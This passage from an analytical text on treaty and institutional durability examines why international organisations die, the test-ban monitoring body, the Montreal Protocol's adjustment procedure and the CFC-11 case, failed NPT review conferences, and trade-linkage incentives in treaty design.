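Many international organisations do not last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 that governments created between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 percent, no longer existed by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within their first two decades. Members formally dissolved 58 and let 48 lapse through inactivity. Successors replaced another 61, and 40 merged with other organisations or were absorbed by them. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

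An organisation's mandate affected its chance of survival. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted replaced and merged organisations as survivors, technical and scientific ones ended at roughly half the rate of economic ones, and security organisations at nearly 1.8 times the economic rate. The First World War and its aftermath ended only 2 of 19 technical bodies, but both of the security bodies that existed in 1914. The postal and telegraph unions of the nineteenth century are still working. This seems to favour a technical mandate, though a body set up to limit weapons still has a security mandate even if it hires technical staff. The security category also mixes alliances with disarmament bodies, and an alliance may reasonably end because its enemy has gone.

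Debre and Dijkstra asked why some organisations survive pressures that end others. They sampled 150 from a list of 534, in proportion to policy field and region, and made sure to include the most prominent, such as the UN and NATO. An organisation counted as alive if it had at least three member states, a secretariat and a full meeting at least every ten years. They followed each one from its founding, the earliest in 1815, until 2014.

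They distinguished three kinds of failure:

| Outcome by 2014 | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death: the work stops, and no other organisation takes it over | 36 | The African Timber Organization |
| Replacement: a new organisation takes over | 16 | The World Trade Organization succeeded the old tariff agreement, GATT |
| Integration: an existing organisation absorbs it | 9 | The Schengen agreement on open borders became part of the European Union |
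| Still alive | 89 | NATO |

Debre and Dijkstra measured secretariat size by whether an organisation had more or fewer than 50 permanent staff. They chose 50 because it was about the median, and because smaller secretariats mostly provide basic services while larger ones also help to make policy. To measure flexibility, they recorded from the founding treaties whether members could withdraw or decide by majority vote, whether the treaty could be amended or had an end date, and how precisely it defined the organisation's task.

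They used hazard analysis, the method Fortna applied to ceasefires, and controlled for wars between members, economic decline, how democratic the members were and several other influences. In every model of death that included staff size, organisations with large secretariats were much less likely to die. The four estimates of $\beta$ run from −1.46 to −2.32, which means a large secretariat goes with a yearly risk of death 77 to 90 percent lower. These estimates are imprecise, and the standard error of the smallest allows for a reduction of anywhere from about 20 to 93 percent.

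The combined measure of flexibility had no detectable effect on whether organisations died, and neither did withdrawal or amendment clauses alone. This is some evidence against the argument that flexible treaties last because they can adapt, but the margin of error is again wide. The result is compatible with flexible organisations dying less than half as often as rigid ones or more than twice as often. Only about a quarter of the founding treaties lacked withdrawal or amendment rules, which left few rigid cases to compare. The result also concerns the survival of organisations, so it doesn't contradict Koremenos's evidence about agreements.

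Debre and Dijkstra write in their summary that secretariat size is the only significant variable explaining the death of organisations, but their detailed results show other patterns. Organisations that allowed majority voting had a higher risk of death in roughly their first ten years and a lower one afterwards. In one model, organisations with a narrow task became more likely to die as they aged. Secretariat size did not matter for replacement, which was more common where members had set up weak institutions, without courts or powers of enforcement, and where their votes at the UN had drifted apart.

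The staff figures are a weak point. Exact numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing figures were for organisations that failed. When the historical literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, Debre and Dijkstra recorded the organisation as small. Organisations that ended early may have left little literature, so some could have been classed as small because they had failed. A declining organisation might also lose staff before it ends, in which case its small size would be a result of the decline. Debre and Dijkstra checked old yearbooks for such losses and found only two organisations whose staff had shrunk.

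A harder problem is that powerful states may pay for large secretariats in the organisations they already mean to keep, which is the selection effect again. Debre and Dijkstra raise this possibility but do not claim to settle it. A drafter therefore can't make a treaty safe just by adding staff. Still, the result is evidence against the simplest realist view, since neither wars between members nor shifts in their relative power predicted an organisation's death.

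Large bodies can also die, as four in the sample did: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council and a bureau for computing policy. The first three ended after the Second World War, German rearmament and the end of the Cold War, respectively. Beyond the sample, *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022) identifies 21 major organisations that have died since 1815. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later *What Kills International Organizations?* treats outside shocks as a leading cause, whereas Debre and Dijkstra think such shocks mainly threaten bodies with few staff. Both could be right if a large staff protects an organisation against ordinary neglect but not against the collapse of the political order around it.

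### Alive but inactive

An organisation can keep holding meetings and paying salaries long after it has stopped achieving anything. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations meant to promote free trade among their members. She estimated how much each group of countries would normally trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. If an organisation still met but its members traded less than this, she called it a zombie. About 52 percent were alive by her measure, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

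Trade depends on much besides an organisation's work, so some of the zombie organisations may have been working as well as conditions allowed. Others had found a different use, such as the West African economic community, which achieved little in trade but developed what many observers consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. In a later policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record, which makes it easier to tell a temporary lull from a lasting decline.

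Gray found that organisations were more often alive if their staff had real authority and worked in a city where capable people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees there. The Caribbean Community has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, which was relatively prosperous when the organisation began but later became poor and violent. Consultants reported that junior staff there tended to stay only long enough to improve their CVs. If a treaty's founders choose a seat to please a government, the treaty body may be unable to recruit inspectors decades later.

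The survival of an arms treaty's secretariat is poor evidence that states are still showing restraint. The League of Nations formally existed until 1946, after a world war it had failed to prevent. Restraint can also last without a secretariat. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent, had none until 2004. Cooperation can continue even after an organisation ends. Dijkstra and colleagues (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, studied 26 major organisations that had ended and found that legal arrangements or assets carried over into other bodies in 21 cases.

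### The test ban organisation

The body that monitors for nuclear tests has lasted through several rises and falls in official interest, although its treaty has never entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. Negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the required consensus, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty can enter into force only if 44 named states that had nuclear reactors at the time ratify it.

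The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 without waiting for all 44 ratifications, and its provisional secretariat opened in Vienna the next year. Most people call the commission the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, or CTBTO, though legally that organisation will exist only once the treaty is in force. The commission costs roughly $130 million a year, which the signatories fund through assessed dues. According to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, more than 90 percent of its 337 planned monitoring facilities are working.

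The network uses four methods. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, and analysts can usually tell an explosion, which pushes outward in every direction, from an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault. Underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and other sensors pick up very low-pitched sound in the air. A fourth set of stations filters the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The data go to Vienna and every signatory can use them, so a small country doesn't have to trust American or Russian intelligence. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Governments also use its data for tsunami warnings, which gives them a reason to maintain the stations even when nobody is worried about testing.

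Ratification has since gone backwards. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Trump's first administration said it would not seek ratification. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its own ratification, saying it wanted the same status as the United States, but it remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations in the network. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that 179 states had ratified the treaty after Tonga did so in July 2026, but that nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required had not. Besides Russia, these are the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed.

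States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and have carried out fewer than a dozen since. Most of this decline was not due to the CTBTO. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, before it existed, and the powers with long testing records could rely increasingly on computer models. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested from 2006 to 2017, all without having signed the treaty. One would expect this record if the treaty had mostly attracted states that were ready to stop.

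The organisation more plausibly helps by reducing the fear that a rival is testing in secret, which could end a moratorium that both sides would prefer to keep. This became important in late 2025, when the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing and Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they denied. In February 2026 an American official alleged that China had carried out a small secret test in June 2020. The CTBTO answered that its network had recorded two very weak seismic events, twelve seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test, but that it could not determine their cause from the data. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level.

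By early November 2026 no state was publicly known to have resumed testing. The CTBTO's data had made a large test very hard to hide, but could not settle a dispute about a tiny one. The treaty provides for settling such disputes by on-site inspection, in which a team searches the suspected area for radioactive gas, disturbed ground and other traces. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes 250 experts meeting in the desert that month to practise an inspection. It was the third large exercise of this kind, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. No government can demand a real inspection until the treaty enters into force.

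## Scheduling reviews and making the limits adjustable

A treaty's staff can report that a limit no longer fits the danger, but only the parties can change it. Once alarm over the crisis has faded, they may see no reason to do so. Drafters can prepare for this by setting dates when the parties must meet to review the limits, and by making some changes easier to adopt than a new treaty.

### Conferences, amendments and adjustments

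A review conference is a meeting, scheduled in the treaty, where the parties examine how the treaty is working. Delegates can raise complaints, reaffirm commitments and make recommendations, but nothing they agree to there changes the legal limits. An amendment can change any part of a treaty, but it normally binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment is a change to a treaty's limits that binds all parties without fresh ratification.

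| Device | What it can change | Whom it binds | If a government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review conference | Political promises | Nobody, in law | The limits stay as they were |
| Amendment | Any part of the treaty | The states that ratify it | That state keeps the old limits |
| Adjustment | Existing limits, usually numbers and dates | Every party | The new limits apply to that state too |

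Once ministers lose interest, most governments do nothing. Review conferences still take place because officials only have to attend, but those officials rarely have permission to concede much. Neglect affects amendments most. Fear of nuclear terrorism after September 2001 helped produce an amendment extending the convention on protecting nuclear material to material that states use or store at home. The parties adopted it in July 2005, but too few ratified it for it to take effect until May 2016. The NPT's amendment rule requires the approval of all five nuclear powers, among others, and nobody has ever used it.

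An adjustment procedure helps a treaty survive indifference, because a government that isn't paying attention is still bound by the new limits. Governments rarely agree to such a procedure for that reason, and when they do, they restrict it to narrow technical matters.

### The Montreal Protocol's procedure

The ozone treaty has the best-known adjustment procedure. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and exchanging information but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The convention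 already provided for meetings and for adding protocols, so negotiators had a forum in which to respond.

The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to hold their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by half from 1998. Consumption of halons, used in fire extinguishers, only had to stop growing from 1992. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) reproduces the original wording, under which the 50 percent cut would take effect by default unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that no longer wanted the cut would therefore have had to organise a large majority to stop it.

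The negotiators expected the numbers to change. In the current text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the procedure has these steps:

1. At least every four years, beginning in 1990, the parties assess the limits. They must convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, and the panels report within a year. Separate panels now cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics.
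2. Drawing on the assessment, a party can propose a change to the amount or timing of a limit. The secretariat sends the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they exhaust all efforts, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
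4. The UN, which keeps the official text, notifies every party, and the change normally binds all of them six months later. No party can opt out of it, though a party that finds it intolerable can withdraw from the Protocol on a year's notice.

Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption, which protected the few industrial countries that used most of the chemicals. The UN Environment Programme's *The London Amendment (1990)* records the switch to requiring majorities among both industrial and developing countries. Developing countries thus gained the power to block changes as a group before their own limits began to constrain them. The parties have apparently never needed to vote on an adjustment, but the rule probably affects how they bargain, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to ask for an exemption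 or a later date instead of refusing outright.

An adjustment can change only a few words. One in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as less harmful substitutes for CFCs, by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight". Delegates adopted it in Vienna on 7 December 1995. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the new limits took effect for all parties eight months later, on 5 August 1996.

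### How the controls tightened and spread

The parties tightened the limits on CFCs in industrial countries twice in the Protocol's first five years:

| Decision | Limit on the main CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Half from 1995, 15 percent from 1997, none from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | A quarter from 1994, none from 1996 |

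An adjustment could tighten limits only on chemicals the Protocol already covered, so the parties needed amendments to add new ones. In 1990 they added other CFCs and two solvents, and in 1992 HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide. In 2007 they used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs in developing countries from 2040 to 2030, apart from small amounts for uses such as servicing old equipment. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings that adopted adjustments, the last in 2018.

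The London meeting of June 1990 allows a fairly close comparison, because the same governments adopted both the adjustments and an amendment within three days. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives 7 March 1991 as the date when the adjustments entered into force. The amendment entered into force in August 1992, but only for the states that had ratified it, and some parties took about twenty years to ratify. The comparison is imperfect because the two changes covered different chemicals, but that difference can't easily explain so large a gap.

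The dramatic tightening of the limits in 1990 and 1992 is weaker evidence of durability than it seems. The ozone hole was still news, scientists were finding ozone losses over populated latitudes, and substitutes for CFCs were becoming available. Frightened governments might have agreed to the same cuts under a clumsier procedure. The later changes are a better test, although by then many governments had a second motive, since CFCs and HCFCs also warm the climate.

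Countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016 solely to limit climate change. It restricts hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the earlier gases in cooling equipment and do not destroy ozone, but are powerful greenhouse gases. Industrial countries began cutting HFCs in 2019 and must cut them by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries had to stop increasing their consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80 percent by 2045. A group of hotter countries that includes India starts in 2028 and must cut by 85 percent by 2047. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

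Kigali also shows how slowly parties can ratify an amendment. China and India ratified it in 2021 and the United States in 2022. VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026) reported that 174 of 198 parties had ratified it by September 2026, almost ten years after adoption. Iran told the parties that November that American and Israeli attacks had delayed its ratification, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges stronger global efforts to safeguard ozone layer* (2026). An adjustment would have bound Iran without ratification.

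Parties can also use flexibility to loosen limits. In 2005, the first year of the ban on methyl bromide in industrial countries, exemptions for "critical uses" let American farmers keep using more than a third of the 1991 amount. The exemptions shrank over the following decade, and they probably helped keep the United States inside a ban that its growers disliked. The 2018 adjustment permitted some minor uses of HCFCs, such as in rocket manufacture and burn treatments.

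The ozone layer is recovering, though slowly, because CFCs remain in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. According to the 2022 assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The next full assessment is due on 31 December 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a page from NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency.

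The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, mainly because of the weather. It measured 10.5 million square miles, and scientists quoted in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak levels.

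A more serious problem is that the Protocol's old definition of "production" leaves out chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because the negotiators expected little to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that this use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6 percent escapes, against the 0.5 percent that experts had assumed. At that rate, recovery over the middle latitudes could come about seven years late. The adjustment procedure may not help much, since it lets parties change the limits on production but not the definition. Changing the definition would probably take an amendment.

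### The CFC-11 emissions

By 2010 reported production of CFC-11, once the main gas in foam insulation, had fallen to almost nothing worldwide. In May 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of the gas in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had been before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain the rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

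The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and most of those it reached admitted using the gas because it was cheaper. In November 2018 the parties met in Quito and asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate. Six months later, another group of scientists traced 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They estimated where the gas had come from using wind patterns and measurements at stations in South Korea and Japan. Meanwhile, China had raided factories, prosecuted producers and tightened its controls. In February 2021 two further papers in *Nature* reported that global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes below their 2014–17 average, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

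The system therefore corrected a large violation more than thirty years after the original alarm. Three things made this possible. The evidence came from atmospheric measurements, which no government could suppress. The parties were already due to meet within months, so China had to have an answer ready. The panels let the parties ask technical questions before anyone made a formal accusation. The parties never formally declared China in breach, which annoyed some campaigners but may have made cooperation easier.

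It was not an especially hard test, though. The culprits seem to have been small firms breaking Chinese law to save money, and the Chinese government gained little from protecting them, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme belonged to the state. Detection also took about six years from the first rise in emissions. Some ozone is lost during such a delay, but a six-year detection delay ($d$ in the earlier formula for exposure, $E = r + d - b$) would be disastrous for most weapons treaties.

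The scientists who found the CFC-11 were not the treaty's inspectors either. National agencies and universities paid for the stations, which cover some regions much better than others. A similar problem was on the agenda when the parties returned to Kigali in November 2026. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported concern over a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries declare and the amounts that scientists estimate from the atmosphere. HFC-23 is a by-product of making another refrigerant.

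### The NPT review conferences

The parties to the NPT have held a review conference every five years since 1975, except that the pandemic moved the 2020 meeting to 2022. They try to agree on a final document that judges how well states have kept the treaty and recommends next steps. The last four conferences went as follows:

| Year | Final document | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yes, with a 64-point action plan | The United States and Russia had just signed New START, and the parties promised a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
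| 2015 | No | The United States opposed a plan to convene the Middle East conference, which had still not taken place |
| 2022 | No | Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | The United States insisted on a paragraph about Iran, which Iran refused to accept |

The parties reached agreement in 2010 by making a promise that they could not keep, which contributed to the failure in 2015. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the parties had never before failed at three conferences in a row.

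In 2026 the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft unusually early and kept cutting whatever a delegation could not accept. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the text shrank from 13 pages to eight. It lost its references to North Korea's weapons and to safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. The five nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The final draft still said that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Viet saw that he had no consensus and did not put the document forward, so no delegation had to block it in public.

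On the last day, the United States proposed saving only the draft's improvements to the review process, but Russia and China opposed this and it failed. A Dutch-backed proposal to hold the next conference in 2030 also failed, so the parties will hold their next review in 2031.

### Whether failure weakened restraint

An American delegate said that the parties might have seen "the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, replied in effect that the treaty's legal obligations remained. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports both remarks. The record mostly supports Nakamitsu. No state has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea, which first tested one in 2006, and no other party has left the treaty. Iran was attacked twice within eight months but still attended the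 2026 conference in New York as a party.

The results of earlier conferences are also poor predictors of restraint. The 1990 conference failed, and over the next four years South Africa, China, France and Ukraine joined the treaty. The 2000 conference agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament, but North Korea announced its exit less than three years later. Governments decide whether to build nuclear weapons by looking at their enemies, their allies and the likely penalties, and a final document has little effect on any of these.

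Elbahtimy rejects this reassurance as "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty's strength comes from its political authority, which parties deplete when they cannot agree on its basic principles. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the treaty's record against proliferation impressive but warns that governments may find it increasingly hard to justify putting effort into it. Such damage could take decades to appear, and three failures since 2015 are not enough to rule it out.

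The nuclear powers' restraint has clearly weakened in those years. New START expired, China's arsenal grew quickly and threats to resume testing returned. But rivalry among these states is the most likely cause of both the weaker restraint and the failed conferences, so neither should be blamed on the other. Even an agreed text in 2026 would not have shown much restraint, because the final draft had dropped its calls for urgent disarmament and for a successor to New START. The clearer effect of the failed conferences is that the treaty has stopped adapting. The rejected text would have required the nuclear powers to discuss their national reports with the other parties in person, a modest form of accountability that they have now avoided for at least another five years.

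### A stage for grievances

Some observers think that scheduled conferences do harm. A government with a complaint knows years in advance when diplomats will gather and that they will want its consent. It risks little by blocking agreement, because the treaty continues either way. Chatham House sees review conferences becoming a place to air regional and bilateral grievances. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that each of the last three failures was over a single regional issue, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues even if they cannot ignore them. In 2026 the quarrel began on the first day, when the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents.

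The practice of deciding by consensus makes this much worse. Suppose that each of the NPT's 191 parties independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing a text. The text would then have a $0.99^{191}$, or about 15 percent, chance of passing. Under a two-thirds rule, it would pass almost every time. Real governments influence one another, and most would rather not block a text alone, but a powerful government defending its conduct in a war may be willing to.

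Yet discontented states could also air their grievances at the 1985 conference, when nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq four years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to succeed more than they wanted to embarrass each other, so they agreed to keep their quarrels from wrecking the conference, and the parties reached consensus. Conferences also give the contented majority a chance to speak. In 2026 supporters of the test-ban treaty kept language backing it in at least the draft, despite an American attempt to delete it. Abolishing the conferences would end these opportunities without resolving the grievances, and a state with nowhere to complain might be more inclined to leave the treaty.

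### When a review renews a treaty

A review conference needs new information to act on. Every four years, the ozone panels give the parties new measurements and information about substitutes, so delegates don't have to repeat the previous debate. The NPT conferences also receive evidence, including the International Atomic Energy Agency's findings on Iran, but most of it concerns the conduct of particular states, and the accused state takes part and can block agreement. Disputes about quantities or dates are easier to settle than disputes about guilt because delegates can compromise, for example by choosing a deadline between 2030 and 2040.

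A treaty must also require someone to respond to the evidence. A report that goes to no particular meeting, or to one without the power to act on it, can be ignored indefinitely. The ozone assessments are delivered in time for annual meetings where the parties can change the limits, and any party can put a proposal on the agenda. With meetings every year, China could not have avoided the CFC-11 issue in 2018 by waiting for the other parties to forget it.

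The voting rule has to let a majority make binding decisions. The NPT review conferences' rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but the parties have never used it on a final document. Outvoting the United States or Russia on a text that binds nobody would achieve little. In 1995, when the treaty let a majority make a binding decision on its extension, opponents bargained instead of blocking.

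Arms control treaties can meet all these conditions on a narrow subject. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows technical changes to its lists of chemicals without ratification. A change binds all parties if the executive council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the full conference decides. After the 2018 Salisbury attack, which used a type of nerve agent missing from the lists, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents, and Russia made a competing proposal. In November 2019 the parties adopted versions of both, which took effect in June 2020. The change made more chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. It was probably easier to accept because it didn't expand the convention's basic ban, which already covered any chemical used as a weapon.

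Majority rule can also drive out the minority. The International Whaling Commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters vote, but a member that objects in time is exempt. When the commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, Norway objected, and it has hunted commercially under that objection since 1993. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure, spent three decades trying to reverse the ban, and left the commission in 2019. A determined state can ignore a new limit if the treaty lets it opt out; otherwise it must comply, cheat or leave. The ozone treaty's double majority reduces this danger because neither rich nor poor countries can impose a change on most of the other group. An arms treaty would need similar protection for the few states that hold the weapons, though this would let them block some of the changes that the others want most.

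## Tying restraint to other benefits and penalties

Issue linkage ties compliance on one subject to benefits or penalties on another. This gives a government another reason to comply when it has stopped worrying about the original danger and may no longer want any limit. For example, a country that no longer thinks about the ozone layer may still comply with an ozone treaty so that it can sell refrigerators abroad. In the model of staying and leaving, linkage adds to $B$ or $C$, the terms that do not shrink as memory of the crisis fades.

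### Kinds of link

The simplest link is for other parties to cover a state's costs, which they can do in instalments as it does the work. But the payers have to keep finding the money while their own interest in the danger fades. One remedy is to collect the money early, while governments are still alarmed enough to give it, as two proposed schemes would. Druzin (2016) proposes that each government pay a deposit when it joins and forfeit it if it breaks the treaty, mainly to show the others that it means to comply. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a fund whose refunds leave members no incentive to exit.

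Access to technology attracts states to a treaty but may not keep them in it once they have the technology. The NPT promises its parties help with peaceful nuclear energy, and a state that has learned to run a reactor keeps that knowledge if it leaves. Supplies that need replacing give the supplier more lasting influence. Russia provides the fuel for Iran's reactor at Bushehr and takes back the spent fuel, so Iran continues to need Russian deliveries.

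Under a trade ban, members refuse to trade certain goods with outsiders. Since 2000, the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its members from trading some chemicals with countries that have not joined. Outsiders lose more trade under such a ban as membership grows.

Sanctions can also return automatically. Governments normally have to agree before they impose sanctions together, so a friend of the violator may block them. Under a "snapback" clause, governments lift existing sanctions, but the sanctions return after a complaint unless governments agree to keep them lifted. The violator's friend then can't block them by withholding agreement.

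### The trade-restriction game

The economist Scott Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of a trade ban might keep every country in a treaty, provided that the treaty also required a minimum number of members. If the threat works, no country loses any trade.

The illustrative numbers below follow a later version of the game by Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, in which outsiders retaliate against members' tariffs. Twenty equal states each decide whether to join. Compliance costs a member 10, and its own restraint brings it a private benefit of 2. That restraint also helps the other nineteen, but each state benefits from the others' restraint whether or not it joins, so this doesn't affect its choice. For every pair made up of a member and an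 outsider, each of the two states loses 1 in trade.

Without the trade loss nobody would join, because joining means paying 10 to gain 2. With it, if $k$ other states are in, joining costs a net 8 plus the lost trade with $19-k$ outsiders, while staying out costs the lost trade with $k$ members. Joining therefore pays if

$$8 + (19-k) < k$$

which means that $k$ must be greater than 13.5.

| Other states already in | Cost of joining, private benefit 2 | Cost of joining, private benefit 0 | Cost of staying out |
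|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 29 | 0 |
| 10 | 17 | 19 | 10 |
| 13 | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| 14 | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| 15 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| 19 | 8 | 10 | 19 |

A state gains by joining only once 14 others have joined. Full membership and zero membership are therefore both stable, since no state gains by being the first to leave or the first to join.

If governments forget the danger and the private benefit falls to 0, full membership still holds, because a state would lose 19 by leaving and only 10 by staying. But the treaty becomes more fragile. With a private benefit of 2, if five states left together, each remaining member would still do better to stay, losing 13 rather than 14. With no private benefit, each would lose 15 by staying, so the rest would leave too.

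The same incentives would keep states in a treaty even if the danger really had disappeared. All twenty would give up 10 each for restraint that no longer served a purpose, because each would lose more by leaving alone. They could still agree to end the treaty together, which is one reason to combine linkage with scheduled reviews.

Starting such a treaty is harder than maintaining it. A minimum participation clause helps by delaying every obligation until enough states have joined. In the example, a state could safely sign a treaty that took effect at 15 members, because it would have no obligations if too few others joined.

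Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students in Germany, who played a card game with similar payoffs in groups of five. In some groups, a single vote was enough to link the two issues. In others, linking took a set majority, and everyone who voted for it then had to contribute. Twenty groups played each version. When trade was worth a lot, 19 groups tried linking under each rule, and 15 succeeded under the single-vote rule and almost all under the majority rule. When trade was worth little, all 20 single-vote groups tried linking, but fewer than half succeeded. Three-quarters of the majority groups tried it and did well.

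Students playing for a few euros are a poor substitute for governments, and real states are unequal. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and the damage they suffer. Depending on those differences, threatening an embargo could secure cooperation, or it could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

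### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol bars its parties from trading CFCs and other controlled chemicals, or products that contain them, with countries that have not joined. The first import bans took effect in 1990. The drafters also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but experts judged this impracticable. The parties could exempt a country that observed the limits without joining, so the ban targeted a country's conduct rather than its failure to sign.

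*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that the threat of a trade ban was credible because members stood to gain from carrying it out. Without a ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to members. As membership grew, the market open to outsiders shrank. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* says this all but forced countries to join after a certain point. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. According to Barrett, the parties never had to impose the restrictions.

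The Protocol also had a minimum participation clause. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Barrett and Dannenberg cite statistical work by Ulrich Wagner, who found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify, as the game predicts.

### The Multilateral Fund

The trade ban threatened China and India less, because they had huge home markets and expected to make many more refrigerators. Both stayed out in 1987. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

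The Multilateral Fund covers new machinery, and its rules for phasing down HFCs also cover higher running costs, training for technicians, the lost profits of a factory that closes and compensation for its workers (UNEP, *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*, 2025). Developing countries have seven seats on the committee that approves projects, and other countries have the remaining seven. This gives recipients some protection against a donor that wants to use the money as leverage in another dispute.

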